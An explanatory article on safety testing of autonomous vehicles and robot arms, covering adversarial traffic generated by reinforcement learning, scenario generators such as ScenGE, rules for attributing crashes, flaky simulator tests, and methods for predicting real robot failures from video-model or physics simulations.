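The network learns by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives rewards and adjusts itself to earn more. A test without a crash earns zero. A test with a crash earns

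−(*p*/*q*) × (*p*/*q*ᵦ)

Here *q* is the distribution the network currently proposes, and *q*ᵦ is the distribution that generated the training tests. Every crash gives a negative reward. Averaged over the training tests, the reward equals minus the average squared weight of the crashes under *q*. It is therefore highest when the proposed traffic makes the crash estimate least variable.

Ordinary reinforcement learning failed at this kind of task. After each test, the algorithm adjusts the network to make every choice in that test more or less likely, depending on the result. But in most tenths of a second, nothing the other vehicles do affects whether the car crashes. On average, those choices add no useful information to the adjustment, but each one adds random noise, which hides the effect of the few choices that matter.

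In dense reinforcement learning, a step is critical if the other vehicles' choices affect the chance of a crash, in practice one within about the next second. The algorithm deletes all other steps from the training data and joins the critical ones as if each directly followed the last. One example of a critical event from Mcity, the university's test facility, is another driver running a red light. Feng and colleagues prove that deleting the other steps leaves the average adjustment unchanged and never makes the adjustments noisier. Under an assumption that holds early in training, the variance falls in proportion to the share of steps that remain.

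The researchers compared the two kinds of learning on a simpler task, in which a network controlled the eight nearest vehicles and earned 20 points for every crash. The dense version discarded 80.5% of the tests entirely and 99.3% of all steps. It learned to cause crashes, while the ordinary version, with all the data, made no progress. In one of the crashes, a vehicle cut in and forced the test car to brake. After 2.8 seconds, a second vehicle came from behind, changed lanes and caused the collision. Deleting the 28 uneventful steps in between lets the algorithm connect the first move to the second.

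The researchers also produced a bad *q* in practice. In the successful version, every training test came from the same traffic, in which the adversary made its dangerous move 1% of the time. In another version, the network generated its own training tests as it learned. Its virtual drivers caused more and more crashes during training, but the final estimate of the crash rate was too low. If such a network stops generating a manoeuvre that could cause a crash, it no longer collects the data that would correct the omission.

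### From 234 million simulated tests to 156 laps

To check the method, Feng and colleagues first estimated the crash rate by brute force, simulating 234 million drives of 400 metres in natural highway traffic. The car crashed 0.158 times per million drives. With the trained adversaries, it crashed about 3,200 times per million, or 20,000 times as often. After weighting, the two rates agreed within the margin of error, both in total and for each type of crash. The weighted impact speeds and near misses also matched, so there is good evidence that the weighting works.

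The table gives the number of tests needed for a 30% margin, here at 90% confidence.

| Setting | Natural traffic | Trained adversaries | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Real car, highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
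| Real car, urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

The real car was a Lincoln MKZ hybrid running Autoware, an open-source driving system. It drove on a 4 km highway loop at the American Center for Mobility in Ypsilanti and on the streets, junctions and roundabouts of Mcity. The simulator tracked the car's position and moved the virtual vehicles in response. If each highway test was one lap, the 156 tests covered about 390 miles. The numbers for natural traffic imply crash rates of roughly 1.2 per million tests on the highway track and 1.4 on the urban one. To reach a 30% margin in so few tests, the car must have had at least 24 virtual crashes on each track.

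The reductions of more than 100,000 times on the tracks apply only to a simplified traffic model. With the detailed model from the simulations, a 4 km test would still have needed between 4,500 and 13,000 laps, which was too many for a university group, so the researchers used a simpler one. Nobody drove 25 million laps for comparison, so the track results lack the brute-force check that the simulation results had. A reduction of about 1,000 to 2,000 times is a better guide to what the method achieves in detailed traffic, though it excludes the training, which ran on 500 processor cores.

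The track tests also didn't require the driving software to detect other vehicles. It received the virtual vehicles' positions by radio, with an average delay of 33 milliseconds. The researchers did draw the vehicles into the car's camera images, but the software took their positions from the radio messages. A car that fails to recognise a lorry in low sun could therefore pass this test. Using a real car does test its physical response, including how quickly its brakes and steering carry out a command, which simulators often get wrong.

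The method is most useful when the software changes, because a developer can repeat a few thousand simulated tests, or a few hundred laps, for every update. The adversaries may not need retraining. When the group tested a second simulated car with adversaries trained against the first, the estimate was still accurate and needed about 1,000 times fewer tests than testing in natural traffic.

The evidence comes from the method's developers, and Feng and colleagues disclose that the University of Michigan was applying for a patent on it. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) extended dense reinforcement learning to adaptive test environments. More recent work cites the method but pursues other approaches. In *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025) place the 2021 study in the history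 of a field that has since moved towards generative models. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) cites dense reinforcement learning as a way to expose failures.

### When the model of natural traffic is wrong

The researchers call their estimates unbiased, meaning only that they have the same average as estimates from simulated natural traffic. The brute-force check used the same traffic model, so it could not reveal an error in that model. Whether the estimates match the crash rate on a real road depends on the accuracy of *p*, the model's description of how people drive.

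In the invented example, the model's rate of sharp cut-ins was 5 per million tests. If real drivers cut in twice as often, the true crash rate is 1.5 per million, with 1.0 from cut-ins and 0.5 from hard braking. But the weights use the model's value of *p*, so each cut-in crash counts half as much as it should and the estimate is still 1.0. Increasing the number of tests from 800 to 80,000 narrows the margin from 30% to 3% but doesn't correct the estimate. If a crash requires three unusual moves in a row, and the model's probability for each is half the true one, the estimated rate of that crash is an eighth of the true rate.

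Errors of this size are plausible because the rarest manoeuvres are the hardest to measure. The 2021 traffic model was based on data from instrumented cars driven in Michigan. Feng and colleagues kept only the data from highways, in daylight, on dry roads and at 20 to 40 metres per second, which left 186 million data points but only 14,000 lane changes. By the formula for a clean record (3/*n*), a kind of lane change that never appears among those 14,000 could still make up as many as one in 4,700. A model that copies the recorded frequencies gives it a probability of zero, so its criticality is also zero and the program never tries it. Zhou and colleagues credit Liu and Feng with the phrase "curse of rarity" for the scarcity of dangerous events in driving data. Importance sampling overcomes that scarcity when testing the car, but it doesn't help measure how often rare manoeuvres occur in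 traffic.

The model also leaves out some behaviour by design. Its vehicles never brake harder than 4 metres per second squared, less than half of what a car can manage on a dry road, so the car ahead never makes a full emergency stop. Each simulated driver chooses its manoeuvres independently in each second, although real drivers often react to the same hazard together. The model has no pedestrians, so the case of the child behind the parked cars never arises.

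For the track tests, the researchers used the Intelligent Driver Model for following other cars and MOBIL for changing lanes, with some randomness added. Both are among the rule-based models that Rahmani and colleagues criticize. The 2021 study itself found that the Intelligent Driver Model, tuned to data from Virginia and Shanghai, produced unnatural speeds and gaps between cars, although the researchers could not make an exact comparison because they lacked the original data. The crash rates from the tracks are therefore evidence that the method runs on a real car, but not estimates of how often that car would crash in Michigan traffic.

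Even a small error in the traffic model can change a comparison with human drivers. The rule-based car of 2021 averaged 513,000 simulated miles between accidents, while Americans averaged 479,000 real miles on highways. Feng and colleagues concluded that the two were similarly safe. But only the car's figure depends on the traffic model, so if the model understated dangerous driving by 10%, correcting it could reverse the order. Comparing the rate at which the simulated human drivers crash into each other with police records would be a useful check.

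The researchers propose to overcome these limits with more data. They say they restricted the experiment to highways, vehicles and a few manoeuvres for convenience, and that the method can cover weather and other road users once somebody has recorded enough natural driving. They expect sensors in cars and along roads to make such recordings cheaper. As with road deaths, about 96 examples are enough to measure a rate to within 20%. If drivers make a manoeuvre once in 100,000 lane changes, that means recording 9.6 million lane changes, nearly 700 times as many as in the 2021 data. A large fleet could collect them in ordinary traffic, and the recordings would not need to include crashes. Another option is to correct the simulator's bias with a limited number of real trials, which researchers have tried with robot arms.

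## ScenGE: crash scenarios written by a language model

The Michigan test could only use manoeuvres already in its traffic model, which had no pedestrians. ScenGE, a test generator developed mainly at Beihang University in Beijing, creates dangerous situations with a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The language model reads a description of a harmless scene and proposes a road user who could make it dangerous. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2025) report in *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* that simulated cars crashed in 82% of the resulting scenarios.

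Like the 18% found for ACAS X, this figure is not a real-world crash rate, and it is useful only if the crashes reveal faults in the cars.

### From a harmless scene to a collision

One of ScenGE's scenarios closely resembles the case of the child behind the parked cars. Suppose the starting prompt describes a car driving straight along a street. ScenGE turns it into a test in five steps:

1. It looks up relevant entries in a small library, which holds 27 traffic regulations from the United States, Germany and China, 100 driving-test questions with answers, and 14 common pre-crash situations from an American government study. The regulations and answers show how road users should behave, and an instruction asks the language model for plausible ways to break the rules.
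2. The language model, QwQ-32B, describes one adversary (its type, position and behaviour), the road and the traffic lights. Here it proposes a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked truck as the car approaches.
3. ScenGE puts these details into a template in Scenic, a programming language for driving scenes, and the simulator CARLA runs the code.
4. CARLA adds ten ordinary vehicles and records their paths. ScenGE selects the four whose paths are most closely related to those of the car and the pedestrian, and alters 60% of each path, centred on its most influential moment.
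5. The tested car drives through the finished scenario.

In the fourth step, ScenGE adjusts each path in small steps to reduce

0.3 × distance from the tested car + 0.2 × distance from the car's line of sight to the pedestrian + 0.5 × roughness of the path

The paper prints this as a sum to maximise, which would push the vehicles away, but its explanation describes reducing each term. Reducing the first term brings vehicles close to the car and leaves it less room. Reducing the second moves them into the car's line of sight, and reducing the third prevents jerky movements that no real vehicle could make. In the pedestrian scenario, one vehicle hides the pedestrian and another ends up in the next lane, so the car sees the pedestrian late, cannot swerve and hits them.

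The template limits the language model's output to what the simulator can run. Generators that let a model write more of the code need other safeguards. *PCASim* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the generated script with the original description, revises the script where the two differ, and chooses the most consistent of several attempts.

ScenGE's altered vehicles follow fixed paths during the test, so the simulation is only partly closed-loop. According to *Seeking to Collide* (2025), almost all language-model generators have a similar limitation, because they write the scenario beforehand and do not adapt it during the run.

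### What crashed, and what retraining changed

The tests started from eight ordinary situations, including a lane change, a left turn across traffic and an obstacle ahead. Every generator produced 800 scenarios, using ten routes for each situation and ten variations of each route. The three driving programs tested were trained by reinforcement learning, using the algorithms PPO, SAC and TD3.

Liu and colleagues compared ScenGE with five other generators. The strongest of the five was ChatScene, which also uses a language model. ChatScene generates a description of a critical scenario, extracts the actors and their behaviour, and produces Scenic code (*Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, 2025). The last column of the table shows how often the SAC car still crashed after training on each generator's scenarios.

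| Generator | Collision rate, average of three cars | Collision rate of the SAC car after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Learning-to-Collide | 40.1% | 21.0% |
| AdvSim | 41.7% | 21.6% |
| Adversarial Trajectory Optimization | 44.0% | 13.5% |
| Carla Scenario Generator | 49.3% | 17.6% |
| ChatScene | 75.1% | 4.3% |
| ScenGE | 82.0% | 3.1% |

The paper's headline improvement of 31.96% is the gap in percentage points between ScenGE and the average of the other five methods. ScenGE's lead over ChatScene is 6.9 points, and ChatScene caused slightly more crashes in two of the eight situations. With 800 scenarios and three cars, each collision rate has a margin of error of about 1.5 points, so the lead is probably real. It is less certain that the accident records helped, since removing them lowered the collision rate by only 1.5 points. Altering six vehicles instead of four also lowered the rate,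 to 78.1%, perhaps because the visible disruption made the cars drive more cautiously.

The comparison lacks a control because it does not give the same three cars' collision rate in the harmless scenes. A test of LMDrive, a more elaborate system that drives from camera and laser data and follows instructions in words, did include harmless scenes. LMDrive's driving score fell from 87.7 in those scenes to 83.7 with the adversary alone and 80.4 with the altered traffic as well. The last two scores had margins of error of about five points, so the test does not clearly show that altering the traffic affected LMDrive.

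In the retraining experiment, the SAC car learned from scenes on eight of the ten routes and then drove unseen scenes on the other two. The paper's text gives 3.1% as the reduction in collisions, but its table shows that this was the collision rate after retraining. The car's overall driving score was 0.947, so it did not avoid collisions simply by standing still. The advantage over ChatScene is small, about two crashes in 160 if the final test used ten scenes per route, as the main experiment did. Training and testing used the same eight situations, so the result does not show how the car would handle a new kind of threat.

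Liu and colleagues also ran the original and retrained software on 140 recordings of real traffic. The retrained version planned paths 21.7% closer to those the human drivers had taken. This suggests its training in simulation carried over to real images, but we cannot tell from replayed recordings whether the software would crash less.

In the last test, the researchers used a real car on a closed road to stage two situations resembling generated ones, 15 times each, at reduced speed. The car failed to react in time in 11 of the 15 runs in which a pedestrian emerged from behind an obstruction, and failed to change its path in nine of the 15 in which a scooter accelerated towards it during a left turn. With so few runs, the failure rate in the pedestrian test could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 92%. The researchers withheld the car's identity for commercial reasons and report no runs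 with a human driver, so nobody can judge whether an attentive person would have done better. The abstract of the version published at the AAAI conference in March 2026 (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) does not mention the closed-road tests.

### Changing the driver, the starting point or the picture

Other generators produce dangerous situations by changing different parts of a scenario.

*One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (Pal, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses a diffusion model to change how one other driver behaves. The model has learned from recordings to turn random noise into realistic vehicle paths over a series of small steps. At each step, the method nudges one vehicle's path towards a chosen danger, such as cutting in and then braking. The model recalculates the path as the tested car moves, so the adversary can respond, unlike ScenGE's scripted vehicles. In 25 scenes, collisions that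 were the tested car's fault rose from 4% to 23% for one driving program and 26% for another. The second program had scored better in normal traffic, but its overall score fell further under attack. The researchers selected the scenes by hand and say they cannot rule out unintentional bias.

AdvScene changes only the initial scene, not how any driver behaves. Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes*, point out that many recordings give an adversary few ways to cause a crash. In one large set from Waymo, the recording car never moves in 20% of the clips, and in 30% nobody else is within 10 metres at the start. AdvScene adds one vehicle and chooses where it starts and where it is heading, then ordinary driving programs take over. Averaged over 12 combinations of programs, collisions that were the tested car's fault rose from 0.15% of runs on recorded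 scenes to 0.97% on AdvScene's. This is far below ScenGE's 82%, but the tested programs were different, no driver was trying to cause a crash, and AdvScene's figure excludes crashes that were someone else's fault. AdvScene has to be retrained for each driving program, because the weaknesses it finds in one do not carry over to others.

*Challenger* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) changes what the cameras see as well as how the traffic moves. Many recent driving systems are end-to-end, meaning that a single neural network turns camera images into a driving plan, so a list of vehicle positions is not enough to test them. *Challenger* refines a dangerous manoeuvre until it is physically plausible, then generates realistic video of it from all the car's cameras. These videos significantly increased the collision rates of leading end-to-end systems, and a scenario that defeated one system often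 defeated others. This may be because the systems share a weakness in driving, or because they all respond badly to some flaw in the generated video.

### When a crash counts as a finding

A generator scored on collisions is not rewarded for making them fair. A crash is plausible if the other road users' actions are physically possible and could happen on a real road. It is avoidable if the tested car could have prevented it by acting once the danger was apparent. It is attributable to the system under test if a careful and competent driver would not have crashed in the same situation. A machine that reacts in a tenth of a second can avoid some crashes that no human driver could, so an avoidable crash is not always attributable.

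ScenGE's evidence is strongest on plausibility. Thirty licensed drivers watched 40 videos of its scenarios and rated their plausibility 4.77 out of 5 on average. The ratings show that drivers believe such events happen, but not how often they happen. The evidence on whether the crashes were avoidable is mixed. Liu and colleagues write that the surrounding vehicles in the pedestrian scenario prevented the car from taking safe evasive action. If so, the crash may show only that the car couldn't avoid a collision once the pedestrian appeared. But the retrained car crashed in only 3.1% of its final tests, which suggests that most such crashes were avoidable, perhaps by slowing down before passing the truck. ScenGE's collision rate doesn't show whether a competent driver would have slowed down.

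Some generators do check whether a careful and competent driver would have avoided the crash. In *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) replay each crash with a model of such a driver in place of the tested system. If the model avoids the crash, they attribute the crash to the system. Their generator, CARS, looks for such crashes, and 88.7% of those it found in city traffic were attributable, about twice the share for the best of the other generators they tested. The share depends on how the competent driver is modeled. Two other driver models gave 79.7% and 97.1%, and only 73.8% of the crashes were attributable under all three. On roundabouts, the share under the main model was 57.5%.

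Researchers also use simpler rules, which can classify the same crash differently. Suppose the tested car is travelling at 50 km/h in its own lane. Another car, driving alongside a metre away at the same speed, suddenly swerves towards it at a sideways speed of 2 metres per second. The cars touch after half a second. A driver who needs one second to react would not have started braking by then.

| Rule | Verdict on the swerve |
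|---|---|
| Every collision counts (ScenGE's collision rate) | A failure |
| A crash is avoidable if the camera and laser scanner detected the other party in at least 90% of the last 60 frames, about three seconds (*Automated and Complete Generation of Traffic Scenarios at Road Junctions* (2024)) | Avoidable, because the other car was in view throughout |
| In a side collision, the tested car is at fault only if it was changing lanes (*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026)) | Not at fault |
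| The tested car is at fault if its front hits something while it is moving faster than 0.5 metres per second (Wu and colleagues) | At fault only if the other car gets in front of it first |
| A crash is attributable if a careful and competent driver would have avoided it (Xiao and colleagues) | Not attributable |

The swerve is plausible, since drivers sometimes lose control or fail to check their mirrors. But the crash was unavoidable and should not count as a failure of the tested car. The rule about detection wrongly counts it as one, because a car can detect another car without knowing that it will swerve. The study that used the rule tested at only 3 metres per second, where three seconds is plenty of time to stop. Under the rule about the front of the car, the result can change if the other car is slightly further ahead, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that tiny changes to a scene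 can shift the blame. They reject any crash between the adversary and the tested car in the first second of a run, but that does not exclude a sudden swerve later on.

The crash can be avoided if the other car makes the same movement more slowly. At half a metre per second, contact comes after two seconds. The competent driver takes one second to react and brakes for the other. Braking at 6 metres per second squared puts the tested car 3 metres further back than it would otherwise have been. If the cars overlapped by 2 metres, the other car now passes in front. A system that does nothing and gets hit has therefore failed, even though the other driver caused the danger.

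With pedestrians, simple rules can have the opposite problem and overcount faults in the software. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* counts every contact with a vulnerable road user as the tested car's fault, even when a child jumps out a metre from the bumper. A developer may still want such a strict rule in training, to encourage caution near parked cars.

Filtering out collisions that were not the tested car's fault can change how generators rank. When Wu and colleagues tested SceneControl, a generator that places the adversary close to the tested car, 9.07% of runs ended in a collision, but only 0.87% ended in one that was the tested car's fault. SceneControl's total collision rate was more than twice AdvScene's, but its rate of collisions that were the tested car's fault was slightly lower.

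### From 520 failures to 15 faults

A search can find the same fault hundreds of times, so even attributable failures are not all separate discoveries. In *SafePlanner*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2026) tested the planning software of Apollo 7.0, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. They read the planner's code to find out which changes of situation it recognizes, such as going from following a lane to stopping at a sign. They then combined these changes with 32 kinds of behaviour by one nearby vehicle and searched for failures.

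The 20,635 tests produced 520 hazardous behaviours, of which at most 113 were collisions. In the others, the car stopped and stayed there, or failed to complete a task such as pulling over. Grouping similar failures reduced the 520 to 156 cases, and tracing their causes revealed 15 faults, 14 of them previously unknown.

One fault caused 50 of the failures. Apollo allows a lane change only if the centres of the two lanes are less than 3.8 metres apart, a limit it calculates from the lane widths on its map plus a small allowance. On one road the measured distance was 3.88 metres, so Apollo did not change lanes, missed its turn and stopped without warning. Another fault appeared in only two tests but was more dangerous. The car detected a stationary vehicle about 20 metres ahead and needed only about 6.5 metres to stop, but hit it because the software that smooths the ride prevented full braking.

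How often a failure appears in the search is therefore a poor guide to its importance. These findings are more useful than a collision rate because engineers can act on them. Kim and colleagues patched four of the 15 faults, and the failures disappeared with no apparent side effects.

### The same test with a different result

The simulator can also cause a crash. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) repeated identical tests in CARLA, the simulator that ScenGE uses, and found significant variation between runs. The variation increased when road users collided or the computer was under heavy load. A test is flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails with nothing changed. In *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022), between 1% and 5% of tests were flaky, depending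 on what counted as a failure.

This much flakiness hardly affects a collision rate of 82%, but it could account for a difference of a percentage point or two between versions of a generator. It matters most when failures are rare. SafePlanner's 520 failures were 2.5% of its tests, so flaky tests could make up much of the total in a similar search if nobody repeated or investigated the failures. SafePlanner's 15 faults are better established because the researchers traced each one to a cause.

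Searches also tend to collect flaky failures. Suppose a search tries 1,000 scenarios, each with a one-in-ten chance of failing. It will report about 100 failures, and if engineers rerun those 100, only about ten will fail again. By then, the search will have spent time on variations of scenarios that were no more dangerous than the rest.

Discarding flaky tests, as the 2022 study did, can hide real faults. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists causes of variation in tests of a small wheeled robot. Some, such as the physics engine, come from the simulation, but others, such as the neural network's response time and delays in messages between the robot's programs, can also occur in the real machine. A car that hits a pedestrian in one run out of ten because its computer was briefly slow has a serious fault. Testers should therefore run each failing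 scenario many times, report how often it fails, and find the cause of the variation before discarding any tests.

Repeating a test does not expose an error that the simulator makes every time, but running it in a second simulator can. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020) ran the same pedestrian-detection tests in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, and the safety verdicts often differed. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) describes a lane-keeping system tested in three simulators on a 70-metre road with three bends. The car left its lane in two simulators but not in the third.

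They then measured how many of the failures found using one simulator also occurred in the others, and only 47% did. Their own method, MultiSim, runs every scenario in two simulators during the search and favours those with matching results, which raised the share to 70%. These figures come from lane-keeping on empty roads and may differ for crashes in traffic. ScenGE also produced many collisions in a second simulator, MetaDrive, but that doesn't show whether any particular scenario ends the same way in both simulators.

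These corrections multiply. Suppose a generator reports 1,000 crashes, half of them recur in a second simulator, and half of those are attributable to the tested car, leaving 250. If each fault causes about 35 failures, as in SafePlanner, those 250 crashes come from about seven faults.

Even when simulators agree, they can share an error. If neither reproduces the glare of a low sun, a car that the glare would blind will pass in both. To find out how often a simulator is right, testers have to run the same scenarios on the real machine and compare the results.

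## Robot arms: predicting real failures from simulated ones

Comparing a simulator with the real machine is easier for a robot arm than for a car. If an arm on a table drops a toy banana, nobody gets hurt, and an operator can put the banana back and start again. Researchers can therefore run the same tasks many times in simulation and on hardware, and measure how well the results agree.

The system under test is the robot's policy, a trained neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Testing a policy on hardware is slow because somebody has to reset the objects after every attempt, and every new version needs new trials. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 2,500 trials of a policy called OpenVLA took 100 hours of human work.

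Two research groups tried to replace some of this work in studies from late 2025. Google DeepMind ran policies inside a video generator and compared the outcomes with those of more than 1,600 real trials. A group based mainly at Princeton University used a small number of real trials to correct a large number of simulated ones.

### A video generator as the simulator

DeepMind's simulator is a world model built from Veo 2, the company's text-to-video generator. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) describe how they trained Veo 2 further on recordings of robots at work.

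An ordinary video generator continues a scene in any way that looks likely. The retrained version is action-conditioned, meaning that it also receives a list of the robot's future positions and has to generate a video in which the arms follow that list. From the same first image, one list should lead to a grasp and another to a near miss. Without this conditioning, the video would show what robots usually do in such a scene, whatever actions the policy output.

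A simulated trial is a loop with three steps:

1. The policy receives the current camera images and the instruction, and plans one second of movement as 50 commands.
2. The video model takes the same images and the planned positions, and generates what the cameras would record next.
3. The generated images go back to the policy, which plans its next movement from them.

This closed-loop simulation runs until the video is eight seconds long.

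The robot has two arms and four cameras: one above the table, one at the side and one on each wrist. A gripper can hide an object from the overhead camera while the wrist camera still has a clear view of it, so the policy needs all four. The researchers tile the four images into a single frame and have Veo generate it all at once, which helps keep the views consistent.

A physics simulator would need a 3D model of every object, with its weight and friction. Soft objects and people are especially hard to model, and making the images look real enough can take experts months. A video model needs only a starting image, but no equations prevent it from generating something physically impossible.

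### Ranking eight policies

Choromanski and colleagues tested eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy on five tasks, such as putting grapes into one compartment of a box. They made 80 test cases by combining different arrangements of objects with different wordings of the instruction, some misspelled and some in Spanish. Each policy attempted them in simulation and on the real robot. People watched the generated videos and marked each attempt as a success or failure.

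The researchers used two measures of agreement. The Pearson correlation shows how closely the predicted and real success rates follow a straight line, with 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for no linear relationship. The other measure, mean maximum rank violation, shows how costly the simulator's ranking mistakes are. For *n* policies with real success rates *R*₁ to *R*ₙ, it is

(1/*n*) × Σᵢ maxⱼ ( |*R*ᵢ − *R*ⱼ| if the simulator puts *i* and *j* in the wrong order, otherwise 0 )

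For each policy, this metric takes the simulator's worst error in ranking it against another policy, measured by the real difference between the two. It then averages these errors over all the policies. Ranking a bad policy above a good one therefore counts much more than swapping two that are almost equally good.

Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Policy | Real success rate | Predicted success rate | Largest rank violation |
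|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 50% | 0.10 (ranked below B) |
| B | 70% | 55% | 0.10 (ranked above A) |
| C | 40% | 20% | 0 |

The simulator ranks the wrong policy first, and all its predictions are 15 to 30 points too low. Its scores still look good, with a mean maximum rank violation of 0.2/3, or about 0.07, and a correlation of 0.93. Neither measure penalizes an error that shifts every prediction by the same amount.

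DeepMind's results had the same kind of error. The video model ranked the eight policies accurately, and its predicted success rates had a strong linear correlation with the real ones but were consistently lower. A developer could use the model to choose between two versions of a policy but not to find out how often either would succeed.

The model's known faults probably explain at least part of the shortfall. It handles contact poorly, especially with small objects, and in one video a new object appears while the gripper is holding another. A grasp that would have worked on the real robot can fail in such a video. Eight seconds is also too short for many household jobs, and the researchers have not yet reached their goal of generating consistent video of a minute or more.

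### Moving the test to unfamiliar scenes

The same system can test a policy in scenes that nobody has set up. An image editor changes the overhead picture to match a written description, such as by adding a pink brush to a scene with a banana. A second version of Veo generates the matching views from the other three cameras, and the simulation starts from these four views.

The researchers made four kinds of change: a coloured cloth on the table, a small soft toy as a distraction, a large soft toy, and an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle. They then built the same scenes on real tables. For the policy that had done best in ordinary scenes, the video model correctly predicted that the soft toys would matter least, the cloth more and the unfamiliar object most. The rank violation was 0.06 and the correlation 0.86, with predictions again too low. With only four points, predictions unrelated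 to reality would still give a correlation of at least 0.86 about 7% of the time.

The videos also showed why the policy failed. When asked to put the pink brush in a bowl, it reached for the familiar banana instead. Developers can respond by collecting more demonstrations with unfamiliar objects, a step that a success rate alone would not have suggested.

Some of the same researchers had earlier developed a simpler method called predictive red teaming (red teaming means deliberately looking for ways to make a system fail). It also edits images of ordinary scenes, but it doesn't simulate what happens next. Instead, it measures how unusual the edited first image is and predicts worse performance in more unusual scenes. This can rank kinds of change by difficulty without moving a robot. However, it can't predict what the robot would do, which is usually what matters for safety. Faced with an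 unfamiliar object, a robot might fail harmlessly by stopping, or it might knock the object onto somebody.

### A hand, a laptop and a pair of scissors

For the safety search, Choromanski and colleagues generated pairs of an edited scene and a request. They used another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to discard any pair that did not meet three conditions:

- The scene contains a hazard, such as a sharp knife, a hot object or a full glass.
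- Recognizing the danger takes both the image and the request. "Pick up the bottle" is harmless until the picture shows that one of the bottles is unsafe to handle.
- The right action is unclear. The request may fit several objects or destinations, the object may need careful handling, or a person may be within reach of the arms.

These conditions exclude requests that are dangerous whatever the policy does, such as pouring bleach over an electronic device. A filter could reject those before the robot moved. In the remaining scenes, testers have to run the policy to find out whether it behaves safely.

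In one scene, a person's hand was near a red block and the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!" In the generated video, the gripper moved to the block and touched the hand. In another scene, a pair of scissors lay on an open laptop. Told to close the laptop, the robot did so without removing the scissors, which could break the screen. The researchers rebuilt both scenes with props, and the real robot made the same mistakes.

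The reproduction is the most important part of this result because it rules out the possibility that the two failures were artifacts of the video model. It also shows that the ordinary success rate is a poor measure of safety. A test that checks only whether the laptop is closed would count closing it on a pair of scissors as a success, because the robot did what it was told.

However, the paper describes examples without giving the number of scenes searched, the share in which the policy behaved unsafely, or the share of simulated failures that the real robot repeated. It also reports no real trials of hazardous scenes in which the simulated robot had behaved safely, so nobody knows how many dangers the search missed.

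### Using real trials to correct simulated ones

If a simulator's predictions are too low by a constant amount, a few real trials can measure the error and correct it. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a method called SureSim. They used a physics simulator, but the method works with any kind of simulator.

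The testers choose a random sample of situations, run each on the real robot and build a matching copy in the simulator. They also run many more situations in simulation only. The estimate of the policy's real performance is

average simulated score over all trials + average of (real score − simulated score) over the paired trials

The second term, called the rectifier, corrects the simulator's bias. The underlying technique, prediction-powered inference, combines a few reliable measurements with many easily obtained predictions. For example, astronomers can use it to count spiral galaxies by checking a small sample of a computer's classifications by eye.

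Suppose a tester runs 1,000 simulated trials and the robot succeeds in 75% of them. The tester then repeats 50 of these trials on the real robot. The robot succeeds in 60% of the real trials, but succeeded in 70% of the same 50 in simulation. The simulator therefore overstates the success rate by 10 points, so the estimated real success rate is 75 − 10 = 65%. The real trials alone would have given 60%, which is too low because those 50 situations were harder than average (70% success in simulation, against 75% for all 1,000).

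How much this helps depends on how well the simulator predicts individual trials. With enough simulated trials, almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the rectifier, which still rests on 50 differences. If real and simulated scores vary equally and have a correlation of *ρ*, then

variance of the differences = 2 × (1 − *ρ*) × variance of the real scores

When real and simulated scores have a correlation of 0.75, their differences have half the variance of the real scores, so the correction is worth making. At 0.5, the variances are equal and the simulator adds nothing. Below 0.5, the tester would do better to average the real trials alone.

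Badithela and colleagues tried the method on two policies. They trained the first only to put a tomato on a plate, then tested it on about 120 other objects, mostly toy kitchen items. Software made a 3D model of each object from one photograph. The score gave partial credit, such as 0.5 for a successful grasp. Tiny differences in position can decide whether a grasp works, so the researchers averaged the scores from 20 slightly shifted simulations for every real starting position. The correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72.

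With 60 paired objects and 700 further simulations, SureSim reduced the width of the 90% confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16. Hardware tests alone would have needed over 25% more real objects, or roughly 75 to 80 instead of 60, to get an interval that narrow. The second policy was π₀, a general-purpose model that the researchers had adapted to seven objects. Its correlation was 0.59, and SureSim saved just over 20% of the hardware trials.

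Adding simulations reduces the need for real trials only up to a point. The researchers ran up to 50,000 simulations for π₀, but the interval stopped shrinking within the first 5,000. After that, only more real trials or a better simulator could have narrowed it.

In one test the simulator did not help. The trials of π₀ had used four starting positions, one of which was much harder than the others in both simulation and reality. When the researchers left out the hard position, the correlation fell from 0.59 to about −0.05, and no version of SureSim did better than real trials alone. The earlier correlation had come largely from the difference between the hard position and the easy ones. At the easy positions, the simulator could not predict which objects the robot would drop.

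SureSim's guarantee also requires the extra simulated situations to be a random sample from the same population as the real trials. No large collection of real objects with matching 3D models exists, so the researchers took the additional objects from a digital library and filtered out kinds that had no real counterpart. If the library objects are easier to grasp than the real ones, the estimate will be too high. In the example above, the simulated average of 75% might mean that the 50 real objects were unusually hard or that the library objects were unusually easy, and the formula gives the same estimate in either case.

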